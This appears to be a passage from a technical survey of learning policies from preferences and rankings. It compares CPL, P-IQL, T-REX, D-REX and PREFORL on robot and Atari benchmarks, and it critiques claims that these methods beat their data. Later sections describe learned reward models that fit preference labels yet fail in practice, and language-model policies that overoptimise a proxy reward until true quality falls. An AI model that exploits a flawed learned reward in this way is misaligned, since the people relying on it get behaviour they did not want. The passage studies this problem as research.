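Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and moves objects. For each task they trained a behaviour policy, aiming for a success rate of about 50%, and recorded 2,500 rollouts with random noise added to the actions. They sampled 64-step segments from these rollouts. In the "dense" condition they used 2,500 segments and labelled every possible pair, about 3.1 million labels in total. In the "sparse" condition, which is closer to the number of labels people could provide, they used 20,000 segments but only 10,000 labels.

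The labels came from an oracle policy instead of people. This policy was trained on the recorded rollouts and new practice in the environment until it reached a 100% success rate. Its value estimates were used to calculate the regret of each segment.

The experiments compared CPL with four other methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cloned all the segments, then trained further on only the preferred ones. P-IQL fitted a reward model to the labels and optimised it with implicit Q-learning, an offline method. PPO, an online method, also used a learned reward but trained in the environment for 3.84 million extra steps. %BC cloned the top 10% or 5% of rollouts. The table gives success rates in percent for policies that received the state directly rather than camera images.

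| | Bin Picking | Button Press | Door Open | Drawer Open | Plate Slide | Sweep Into | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rollouts | 55.6 | 15.6 | 54.0 | 60.1 | 34.4 | 42.3 | 43.6 |
| %BC, top 10% | 62.6 | 18.9 | 57.5 | 61.5 | 39.1 | 49.3 | 48.2 |
| %BC, top 5% | 64.6 | 18.2 | 59.8 | 61.3 | 38.6 | 49.2 | 48.6 |
| Dense: SFT | 66.9 | 21.6 | 63.3 | 62.6 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 51.3 |
| Dense: P-IQL | 70.6 | 16.2 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 49.6 | 60.6 | 56.2 |
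| Dense: PPO (online) | 83.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 | 66.7 | 51.5 | 55.3 | 59.9 |
| Dense: CPL | 80.0 | 24.5 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 61.1 | 70.4 | 66.6 |
| Sparse: SFT | 67.0 | 21.4 | 63.6 | 63.5 | 41.9 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| Sparse: P-IQL | 75.0 | 19.5 | 79.0 | 76.2 | 55.5 | 73.4 | 63.1 |
| Sparse: PPO (online) | 68.0 | 24.5 | 82.8 | 63.2 | 60.7 | 58.2 | 59.6 |
| Sparse: CPL | 83.2 | 29.8 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 56.4 | 81.2 | 67.9 |

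CPL had the highest average in both conditions. It beat P-IQL on every task when labels were dense and on every task except Door Open when they were sparse. It also beat PPO on most tasks, but Hejna and colleagues found PPO hard to tune, so this is weak evidence that practice in the environment doesn't help.

CPL's lead over P-IQL was smaller when the policies learned from camera images. CPL averaged 64.5 and P-IQL 61.5 with dense labels, and 65.4 and 64.9 with sparse labels. Hejna and colleagues suggest that P-IQL caught up because they randomly shifted the training images, which helps a value function generalise and has no equivalent for state data.

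Some of CPL's advantage with dense labels may also come from tuning. In a separate test with 5,000 segments, more labels per segment helped CPL on every task except Plate Slide, while P-IQL sometimes got worse. Hejna and colleagues had tuned every method for 10,000 labels and kept those settings, and they suspect that P-IQL's reward model no longer fitted the labels properly. They reasonably count this against P-IQL, because a method with more parts has more to tune, but it isn't evidence that reward models are worse in principle.

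### Did CPL exceed the best recorded behaviour?

CPL beat both policies cloned from the top fractions of the data on all six tasks. Hejna and colleagues conclude that CPL shows "policy improvement beyond the best behaviors in the dataset". Beating the clones doesn't support that conclusion, because they did far worse than the rollouts they copied.

The clones copied the top 10% or top 5% of 2,500 rollouts, which is 250 or 125 rollouts. Even on Button Press, the hardest task, 389 of the recorded rollouts (15.6%) succeeded, so every rollout the clones copied was a success, as long as the true reward ranks successes above failures. Yet the Button Press clones succeeded less than 19% of the time. CPL's success rate of 24.5% or 29.8% is better than that of a poor copy of the best behaviour, but well below that of the best behaviour, which succeeded every time.

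No policy could have passed this test, since a success rate can't exceed 100%. Testing whether CPL improves on the best rollouts would require a measure that varies among successful rollouts, such as return or completion time.

The claim looks more favourable when judged by average success rate. The starting position of the arm and the goal were random in every episode, so one successful rollout may have had an easy start. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time from random starts is more useful than the policy behind the Bin Picking data, which succeeded 55.6% of the time. Each dataset came from a single behaviour policy, and CPL beat that policy's recorded success rate on every task, so it exceeded the demonstrator's average, in the terms of the first section.

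Part of that gain is unrelated to preferences. The recorded rollouts contained added noise, and cloning averages some of it out. This may be why even the top-fraction clones beat the recorded success rate on all six tasks.

SFT is a better control for CPL than %BC because it used the same segments and labels as CPL. With dense labels, SFT averaged 51.3%, about 8 points above the recorded rollouts, while CPL averaged 66.6%. SFT's second stage copies winning segments and never uses losing ones, so CPL's further 15 points probably come from contrasting the two. This is the best evidence in the experiment that CPL does more than select good behaviour and copy it.

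SFT also had a higher mean than both %BC clones on all six tasks, which suggests that the clones were a weak baseline, although the differences are only 1 to 4 points and usually within the variation between training runs. An obvious explanation is that SFT began by cloning segments from the whole dataset, whereas the clones had at most a tenth of the rollouts. On Bin Picking, a clone of every successful rollout would have had 1,390 rollouts to learn from instead of 250. The experiment has no clone at 25%, 50% or 100%, so we can't tell how much of CPL's lead over %BC would remain against a well-chosen filter.

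The labels also brought in knowledge from outside the recordings. The oracle had been trained on each task until it always succeeded, and it judged segments using what it had learned. P-IQL had the same labels and beat the better clone on five of the six tasks with dense labels and on all six with sparse ones. So it would be fairer to say that CPL improved on mediocre rollouts with help from an expert judge. This is a realistic use of preferences, since human judges also know things that aren't in the recordings, but it isn't evidence of what can be learned from the recordings alone.

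Even the oracle's labels depended on how Hejna and colleagues estimated regret. They tried four theoretically equivalent ways of estimating it from the oracle. On the four tasks for which they report this comparison, any two methods agreed on between 44% and 74% of labels, while random labels would agree on about half. They used the method that usually agreed best with the others. CPL evidently tolerates some error in its labels, but the labels may not have measured regret very well.

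*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback* (2025) also trains a policy with the CPL loss, but its labels come from a vision-language model instead of an oracle of this kind. The model compares two recordings against a written description of the task. It hasn't been trained to perform the task, so there is less reason to expect its labels to follow regret.

Finally, each score is the highest a method reached during training. Hejna and colleagues ran 25 test episodes every 5,000 training steps, averaged the results over eight neighbouring checkpoints and four training runs, and reported the highest average. They acknowledge that this assumes one can stop training before the policy overfits. To find that point in practice, a user would have to run the policy in the environment. Testing on the same schedule takes about 2,500 episodes per training run of 500,000 steps, as many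 as there are rollouts in the dataset. Taking the peak raises every method's score, so it matters less for the ranking of methods than for comparisons with the recorded rollouts.

### Can direct methods go beyond their data?

Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) object in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that direct methods generalise poorly outside the data, which limits their ability to outperform it. The only evidence they cite is a comparison of DPO and PPO on language models, which is weak evidence about robot control.

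The objection does have a plausible basis. In the setting that Tu and colleagues study, a small set of labelled segments comes with a much larger set of unlabelled recordings. A reward model can score every step of those recordings, and a value-learning method can then identify which steps lead to good results. Basic CPL learns only from the labelled segments. In the MetaWorld experiment, this did not put it at a disadvantage to P-IQL, because both methods used the same labelled segments.

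DPPO partly addresses this problem by first training a predictor to estimate which of two whole segments a person would prefer. It can then use the predictor to label any number of new pairs and train the policy on those. The predictor isn't a reward model, since it can't score a single step. Hejna and colleagues used the same predictor when they tried CPL on a few hundred human labels, with mixed results.

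Tu and colleagues compared DPPO with reward-based methods on the D4RL recordings of three simulated robots. The table gives each method's average score across the robots and adds Chen and colleagues' top-10% clones from the previous section. A score of 100 matches an expert's performance. DTR, the method Tu and colleagues propose, combines a learned reward with a version of Decision Transformer.

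| | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO | 37.0 | 55.0 | 102.8 |
| P-IQL | 57.5 | 64.1 | 98.2 |
| DTR | 73.6 | 71.3 | 103.7 |
| Top-10% clone (true returns) | 62.5 | 60.6 | – |

DPPO scored lower on average than the clone on both kinds of data where a comparison is possible. Its scores above 100 on the medium-expert data don't show that it beat the recordings either, because those datasets include an expert's rollouts. These figures support the objection better than the language-model study does.

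They are not a clean comparison, however, because Tu and colleagues reproduced DPPO's medium scores but copied its other scores from An and colleagues. The methods may therefore not have learned from the same labels. The medium datasets account for most of the difference. On the other six, DPPO averages 78.9 and P-IQL 81.2. P-IQL also scored lower than the clone on the medium data, so having a reward model wasn't enough to outperform a simple filter.

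A reward-based method can also do well on such benchmarks for reasons unrelated to its reward model. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites evidence that offline reinforcement learning sometimes performs well with completely wrong rewards. It therefore uses data chosen to prevent this when comparing DPPO with three methods that use implicit Q-learning.

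The objection looks too general. CPL did better than a reward-based method when it had many labels from a judge who took the future into account, while DPPO did worse when the labels were few and came from people. This suggests that the labels matter at least as much as the choice between a direct method and a reward model, although the experiments also differ in their tasks and loss functions. Tu and colleagues focus on a problem with reward models. If a reward model gives a step too much reward, value learning may join pieces of rollouts that don't belong together.

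### Using preferences to choose what to imitate

OPPO, the method in *Beyond Reward*, combines preferences with imitation. An encoder compresses each recorded rollout into a vector of numbers, z, and a policy learns to reproduce the rollout when it receives that vector. Training also adjusts a separate vector, z\*, so that it lies closer to the vectors of preferred rollouts than to those of rejected ones. For each labelled pair, the loss is

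max( d(z\*, z₊) − d(z\*, z₋) + margin, 0 ),

where d measures the difference between two vectors, and z₊ and z₋ belong to the preferred and rejected rollouts. When training is over, the policy receives z\* and acts.

This gives the policy a target that need not match any recorded rollout. Suppose each vector is a single number, d is the distance between two numbers, the rejected rollout is at 1, the preferred one is at 2 and the margin is 0.5. Any z\* of 1.75 or more makes the loss zero, including 3, where there is no rollout. The full method has another loss term on the vectors, which may keep z\* from moving far from the recorded rollouts. What the policy does at 3 depends on how the network generalises, much as it does when a user asks Decision Transformer for a higher return than any in its data.

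*Beyond Reward* tests OPPO more strictly than by comparing it with %BC. It compares the policy given z\* with the same policy given the vector of any rollout in the dataset, including the best. If the policy does better with z\*, preference learning has produced a better target than any single rollout. But this comparison uses the policy's copy of the best rollout, which can be much worse than the rollout itself, as the MetaWorld clones show.

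### Adding failures that nobody recorded

A direct method can learn to avoid an action only if the action appears in a losing segment. *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset* (Qiu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PREFORL, a method that contrasts successful rollouts with failures, some of them synthetic behaviour from outside the data. PREFORL is meant for tasks with sparse rewards, where a value function can greatly overestimate the value of actions that the data hardly cover.

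According to a summary on the site Paper Notes, *Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset* presents a method called PREFORL. The method first divides the rollouts into successes and failures by their true return, so it uses rewards and needs no human labels. It then makes two spoiled versions of each success, one by adding random noise to every action and the other by replacing each action with the one taken in the most similar state from a failed rollout. The policy trains on pairs in which the original success is preferred to a spoiled version, using CPL's loss with the λ term.

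The two kinds of failure should affect the policy differently. The noise scatters evenly around the recorded action, so it holds the policy close to that action rather than pushing it past in any particular direction. An action taken from a failed rollout lies in a particular direction, so it can push the policy beyond the successful action, as in the gripper example. Both versions assume that the altered behaviour is worse. According to the summary, this assumption fails if a small change to a good action is just as good.

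PREFORL scored higher than CPL on all seven benchmark tasks for which the summary gives both scores. The gap was large on some datasets with poor coverage. PREFORL scored 16.3 to CPL's 3.6 on opening a door with a simulated hand, and 28.4 to 13.2 on a hammering task. On a near-expert dataset for moving an object, the scores were almost equal, at 111.2 and 110.2. This fits the idea that invented failures help most when the data lacks real ones.

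The results on the running tasks look more impressive, but they can't show whether a policy beat the best run in its data, because a run counted as a success if it passed a threshold at the 75th percentile of the recorded runs. On one HalfCheetah dataset, PREFORL succeeded 100% of the time, against 47.3% for CPL. Only about a quarter of the recorded runs had passed the threshold, so PREFORL was much more reliable than its data.

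PREFORL was also tested against plain cloning on 16 MetaWorld tasks, using only camera images and expert demonstrations. According to the summary, it scored higher on nearly all the tasks, including a soccer task (67.7 to 25.0) and inserting a peg (73.3 to 49.0). Kumar and colleagues' worst-case result for data from an optimal policy doesn't rule out such gains on particular tasks, and PREFORL adds an assumption that cloning lacks, that departures from the demonstrations are bad.

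The theory behind PREFORL shows that if the invented failures cover the possible actions well enough, driving the loss to zero makes the learned policy match the one that produced the successful recordings. PREFORL may get much closer to the best recorded behaviour than a clone does, but even if it matched that policy exactly, it would only equal that behaviour.

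## Learning a reward from fixed rankings, then practising in the environment

T-REX, introduced in the first section, is the best-known method that learns a reward from a fixed ranking and then trains a policy in the environment. We can learn from its results whether a ranking of poor behaviour contains enough information to define good behaviour, but not what fixed data can do alone, because the policy also practises in the environment.

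### How T-REX works

T-REX uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit its reward model to a ranked set of rollouts. The model takes states but not actions as input, so it can learn from video.

In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues had only 12 rollouts per game, which make 66 pairs. They got more training examples by cutting the rollouts into segments of 50 to 100 observations and sampling 6,000 pairs of segments. The segment from the better rollout never started earlier in its game than the segment from the worse one. Otherwise the training data might rank the late stages of a bad game, where the player has made some progress, below the opening of a good one. The rule also favours rewards that increase as the game goes on, which is usually right for Atari but is an assumption about the task.

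They also hid the score and the number of lives from the network so that it couldn't rely on those displays. For the racing game Enduro, training on short segments produced a policy that scored zero, so they switched to pairs of nearly complete rollouts with most of the frames removed.

PPO then trained the policy for 50 million frames per game, which is more than nine days of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

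Practice only helps if the reward model is accurate for behaviour better than any in its training data. Suppose a robot has been recorded running at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, and the faster recordings rank higher. A reward equal to the robot's speed fits this ranking, and practice would push the robot to its top speed. But a reward that peaks at 3 metres per second fits just as well, and practice would keep the robot at that speed. Because the ranking doesn't determine which reward is correct, T-REX relies on the network to extend the trend beyond the recorded behaviour.

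### The Atari results

Brown and colleagues recorded the 12 rollouts from a PPO agent at different points early in its training and ranked them by true score. They also had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rank the same rollouts by watching two recordings side by side and choosing the better one. Each pair got six votes, and the majority decided the label. The clone in the table is behavioural cloning from observation, which infers the recorded actions.

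| Game | Average rollout | Best rollout | Clone | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking | Human labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686.0 | 1,332 | 568 | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 | 63.0% |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 13 | 221.3 | 253.2 | 88.1% |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 8 | 586.8 | 0.03 | 58.6% |
| Hero | 6,742.0 | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 | 2.5 | 77.6% |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −21 | −2.0 | −13.0 | 79.6% |
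| Q\*bert | 627 | 800 | 150 | 32,345.8 | 66,082 | 75.9% |
| Seaquest | 373.3 | 600 | 0 | 747.3 | 655.3 | 80.4% |
| Space Invaders | 332.9 | 600 | 88 | 1,032.5 | 1,005.3 | 84.7% |

T-REX's average over 30 episodes beat the best rollout in seven of the eight games with the true ranking and in five with human rankings. It failed completely on Enduro, where 58.6% of the labels were right, but did well on Beam Rider with 63.0%, so label accuracy doesn't predict the outcome very well.

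The best rollouts were poor, though. In Seaquest the best one scored 600, while an earlier study that combined demonstrations with preferences used a demonstration that scored 101,120. T-REX scored 747, which beats its data but is still terrible play. Each T-REX score is also the best of three training runs, and picking the best run requires the true score, which a user of the method wouldn't have.

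The clone is too weak to be a useful comparison. It learned from actions inferred by a model trained on 20,000 steps of random play, and it did worse than the average rollout in every game. Brown and colleagues also tried cloning only the top X% of the rollouts, but this did no better than cloning all of them, probably because there were only 12 to choose from.

T-REX was also trained on recordings of novice human players, ranked by true score. It scored higher than the best human recording in Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210), Q\*bert (6,869 against 875) and Space Invaders (1,092 against 470), but lower in Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600). Both failures were in games that, like Hero, require the player to find a way through a maze while pursuing several objectives.

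### The simulated robots

Three simulated robots had to run forward as fast as possible without falling. Brown and colleagues again recorded a PPO agent as it learned. For each robot, they built several datasets from the worst rollouts, and each higher "stage" included more of the better ones. This time the clone learned only from the single best rollout in each dataset. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) practises in the environment, as T-REX does, but it uses no ranking, and its reward comes from a classifier trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the recordings. The table gives the distance travelled.

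| Dataset | Best rollout | Clone of the best | GAIL | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, stage 1 | 12.52 | 7.71 | 7.39 | 46.90 |
| HalfCheetah, stage 2 | 44.98 | 23.59 | 8.42 | 61.56 |
| HalfCheetah, stage 3 | 89.87 | 57.13 | 26.28 | 143.40 |
| Hopper, stage 1 | 3.70 | 3.52 | 8.09 | 15.13 |
| Hopper, stage 2 | 5.40 | 4.41 | 10.99 | 10.10 |
| Hopper, stage 3 | 7.95 | 4.58 | 12.63 | 15.80 |
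| Ant, stage 1 | 1.56 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 4.93 |
| Ant, stage 2 | 54.64 | 26.56 | 5.84 | 7.34 |

T-REX beat the best rollout on seven of the eight datasets. On the other, the second Ant dataset, it travelled only 7.34, compared with 54.64 for the best rollout, and even the clone got further than T-REX.

The Hopper results are weaker evidence for rankings than they look, because GAIL also beat the best rollout on all three Hopper datasets. Practising on this robot can evidently produce a policy that exceeds poor recordings, even when the reward is only for imitating them. The HalfCheetah results are stronger evidence, since T-REX went well above the best rollout there and GAIL stayed far below it. On all three robots, T-REX was helped by the simulator's own penalty for using large forces, which was part of its reward, although that penalty alone didn't make the robots move forward.

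T-REX can learn from an imperfect ranking. On the first Hopper dataset, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. Brown and colleagues also replaced the true ranking with the order in which the learning agent had produced the rollouts, assuming that later attempts were better. T-REX still beat the best rollout on the same seven datasets. Someone with recordings of an improving learner might therefore not need to label them.

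### Did the reward extrapolate, or did the search get lucky?

A policy can beat its data because the learned reward accurately scores behaviour better than any in the data, or because the policy happens to find valuable behaviour while practising. To separate the two, Brown and colleagues took rollouts much better than any used in training and compared the return predicted by the reward model with the true one. The predictions were good for Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, so in these five games the policy probably beat its data because of the learned reward.

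Q\*bert had the biggest gain, even though its reward model extrapolated poorly. The policy trained with PPO had learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, which none of the recordings showed. The score was even higher with human rankings (66,082), although about a quarter of those labels were wrong. This suggests that the score didn't depend on how accurate the reward model was.

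The reward model for Pong was also poor, because it rewarded long games without a clear winner. Rewarding long games may be enough to beat a best rollout of −6, since a player who keeps the ball in play longer can lose by less. So two of the seven Atari successes are little evidence of whether a reward learned from rankings extrapolates beyond the data.

*SPLASH! (2025)*, which builds on this work for long adversarial tasks, points out that different sections of such a task are hard to compare. A segment from the opening may have little in common with one from the endgame, and T-REX's rule about starting times only partly addresses this.

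### Making the ranking by adding noise

D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), described in the first section, ranks noisy runs of a clone instead of asking people for a ranking. With probability ε, a random action replaces the clone's own, so ε = 0 gives the plain clone and ε = 1 gives random behaviour. D-REX assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. The rest of the procedure is the same as in T-REX.

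Brown and colleagues used 10 demonstrations for each Atari game and one for each robot, and generated 100 noisy rollouts from each clone. Performance fell almost steadily as the noise increased. The reward model has to extrapolate this trend in the other direction, to behaviour better than the clone's.

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. On the robots, it scored 972.9 on HalfCheetah, where the only demonstration scored 187.7, and 2,072 on Hopper, where the best scored 1,167.9. GAIL again did better on Hopper, with 2,700.2. The Atari table includes a control, a policy trained with a reward of +1 for every step it stays alive.

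| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | +1 per step | D-REX | D-REX, worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 5,583.5 | 7,220.0 | 2,916 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 68.9 | 94.7 | 62 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 0 | 247.9 | 152 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −5.3 | −9.5 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 17,073.8 | 22,543.8 | 7,675 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 1 | 801.0 | 800 |
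| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 624 | 1,122.5 | 575 |

An agent trained on the +1 reward, which contains no information from the demonstrations, still beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert. Practising for 50 million frames while trying not to die is enough to get quite good at some Atari games. D-REX scored higher than this control in every game except Pong, so its reward model had learned something more than survival. This is clearest in Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can survive indefinitely by doing nothing and the control scored close to zero.

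As the last column shows, the worst D-REX episode beat the best demonstration in five of the seven games, so a few lucky episodes can't explain the improvement. However, these results, like those for T-REX, come from the best of three training runs.

D-REX also needed a hint that doing nothing is bad. Without it, the policy sometimes stayed at the start screen and collected small rewards forever. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding recordings of a player who does nothing and ranking them last. This is sensible for Atari, but they acknowledge that doing nothing can be the best action when a task is very risky.

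### A condition for beating the demonstrator

The D-REX paper also proves a condition under which a learned reward is good enough. Brown and colleagues write the learned reward as a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The features can be as complicated as the outputs of a neural network. The policy is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator if

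J(π\*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ).

J(π\*) is the expected return of the optimal policy, and J(D) is the average return of the demonstrations, both under the true reward. ‖ε‖∞ is the learned reward's largest error in any state. ε_Φ measures how differently the learned and optimal policies behave. It is the largest difference, across features, between a feature's expected discounted total under one policy and under the other. So the demonstrations must be far enough below optimal, the learned reward accurate enough, and the learned policy close enough to the optimal one.

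If γ = 0.99 and the reward is never wrong by more than 0.01, the last term is 2 × 0.01/0.01 = 2. This is small if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the highest possible return is then 100. If the optimal policy returns 60, the demonstrations average 50, and ε_Φ is 1, the left side is 10 and the right side is 3, so the policy will beat the average demonstration.

The learned policy may still do worse than the best demonstration. The proof shows that the policy's return falls short of the optimum by no more than the right side of the inequality, so here it returns at least 57. If the best demonstration returned 58, the policy would not be guaranteed to beat it. Replacing J(D) with the best demonstration's return would extend the guarantee to that demonstration, but the condition is then harder to meet. Here the left side would be only 2, which is too small.

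The condition is also very sensitive to isolated errors. If the reward is wrong by 0.5 in one state, the last term is 100, and the guarantee fails even if the policy never goes near that state. Nobody can check the condition from the recordings either, because it covers states that they don't contain.

Rankings should at least make the reward less ambiguous. Brown and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, each randomly chosen comparison rules out half of the remaining wrong reward functions, so seven comparisons would eliminate about 99% of them. They admit that nobody can sample comparisons this way in practice. Noisy versions of a single clone are not a random sample of possible behaviour. The theory in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator (2026)* similarly treats comparisons as extra linear constraints that shrink the set of possible rewards.

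### Rewards that pass the test and fail in practice

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed that the obvious check on a reward model, whether it predicts preferences it wasn't trained on, can be weak evidence that the model is good. They added varying amounts of noise to an expert policy for each of several simulated tasks and labelled all pairs of the resulting rollouts by their true return. They trained a reward model on 52,326 labelled pairs per task, used it to train a policy, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward. The tasks discussed below are Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip to a target, and two in which a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm.

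| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Model's score for the learned-reward policy | Model's score for the true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the reward model scored the bad policy above the good one on every task, which means the failure came from the learned reward and not from the search. The recordings included noise-free runs of the expert, so these policies ended up far below the best behaviour in their data.

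The feeding task shows how this happens. In almost all of the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Suppose the mouth is at position 0 and the spoon is 10 centimetres in front of it, at position 10. The true reward increases as the spoon gets closer to the mouth. A reward that increases as the position number decreases puts 10, 5 and 0 in the same order, so it predicts the labels almost perfectly. But it is also higher at −5 than at 0, and the trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and towards the back of the head.

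In Reacher, high speed happened to correlate slightly with high reward in the data, and the trained arm folded up and spun. More labels didn't help much. Going from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised the test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6% and the success rate from 4% to 10%, but the average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the arm's angular velocity, helped a lot, but it requires someone to know which inputs are irrelevant. This approach also didn't help the feeding robot, whose mistake involved a relevant input.

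*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning (2024)* calls this problem reward confusion and compares it to a known failure in the game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right, so agents learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

The results on HalfCheetah were different. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward got a true return of only 1,237, against 3,447 for the policy trained on the true reward. But the reward model scored them 191 and 816, so it ranked them correctly, and the search had failed to find the better policy. Tien and colleagues attribute the better reward model to the simplicity of the task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. This may also help explain why T-REX did so well on HalfCheetah, since continuing a trend is much easier when there is only one.

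Tien and colleagues tried to solve the problem by penalising the policy for leaving the states in the data, but performance got worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well. *Supervised Reward Inference (2025)* raises the more basic difficulty that a method meant to go beyond the demonstrations can't stay close to them, as an imitation learner can. The paper's method learns from examples with known rewards instead of rankings. It inferred what people wanted from gestures that never picked up or placed anything, and its policies came close to those trained on the true reward (0.822 to 0.903 on a normalised scale). Behaviour can therefore reveal a goal without achieving it, but the system needs another source of information about rewards to connect the behaviour to the goal.

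### How far to optimise a learned reward

Even a fairly good reward model becomes unreliable if a policy optimises it hard enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this with language models, where the policy's actions are answers to prompts and practice means generating new answers. Human labels were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model provided the preferences and served as the true reward. Smaller reward models learned from its labels, and policies then optimised them.

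The amount of optimisation was measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. Let d be its square root. One of the two optimisation methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. For this method, the change in true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

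where α and β depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. In both cases the true reward rises at first and later falls, while the learned reward keeps going up.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers, more than 40 times as many, gives a gain of only 1.16.

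Random errors in the reward model can't fully explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true reward plus independent noise, with the reward and the noise both normally distributed and equal in variance. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise doesn't fit these assumptions or something else is going wrong. Errors like the feeding robot's would explain the fall, since they get worse the further the policy moves.

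Larger reward models and more labels both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on true reward as stopping early, but stopping at the peak still requires knowing the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and that the same formula fits.

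Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the number of labels limits the gain. In their theoretical model, the reward of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain over the starting policy is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

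where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with M has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and because the rewards are independent, the labels say nothing about any other answer. The best a policy can do is to pick the best answer that somebody compared. With p = 1 and no limit on K, 600 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.8σ, and 300,000 allow 5.2σ. That is 500 times as many labels for a ceiling about 37% higher.

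In this model, a policy can never beat the best behaviour in its data, because nothing learned about one answer carries over to another. T-REX depends on the opposite assumption, that similar-looking states have similar rewards.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable true reward grew roughly with √log M. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but extra labels clearly bring rapidly diminishing returns. They used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled answers, and did not train any policies.

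The experiment doesn't confirm the ceiling itself. None of the 128 test prompts appeared in the training data, so the reward models could improve on the starting policy only by generalising from the answers that had been compared. The experiment didn't measure whether any answer the reward models selected was better than all of those.

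## Learning a reward and optimising it on the fixed data

T-REX and D-REX both need an environment to train the policy. Without one, the policy has to learn from the recordings, and most offline methods do this in two stages. The first stage fits a reward model to the preference pairs. The second uses that model to assign a reward to every recorded step, including the many that nobody compared, and then runs an ordinary offline reinforcement learning method on the labelled recordings. P-IQL, one of the methods compared with CPL in the MetaWorld experiment, works this way and uses implicit Q-learning (IQL) for its second stage. IQL comes from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021).

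### How implicit Q-learning joins rollouts

IQL trains two value functions and a policy. Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and V(s) estimates the value of the better recorded actions in s. The losses, each averaged over all recorded steps, are

L_Q = (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²

L_V = |τ − 1[u < 0]| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

L_π = −exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a | s).

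Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and 1[u < 0] is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. (Kostrikov and colleagues print the last loss without its minus sign, which *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) includes.)

The setting τ determines how close V(s) is to the value of the best action recorded in s. At τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average of Q over the actions recorded in s. At τ = 0.9, an action whose Q is above V(s) counts nine times as much as one whose Q is equally far below it, so V(s) moves towards the highest recorded Q. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best recorded action. The policy loss is weighted behaviour cloning, and a larger β puts more weight on actions with high Q.

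In the toy problem, with the true rewards, γ = 1 and τ = 0.9, the values settle as follows.

1. Both recorded actions in state B end the episode, so Q(B, b1) = 1 and Q(B, b2) = 5.
2. The two actions are equally common, so V(B) = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.
3. The loss for Q passes this value back to state A, which gives Q(A, a1) = 5 + 4.6 = 9.6 and Q(A, a2) = 2 + 4.6 = 6.6.
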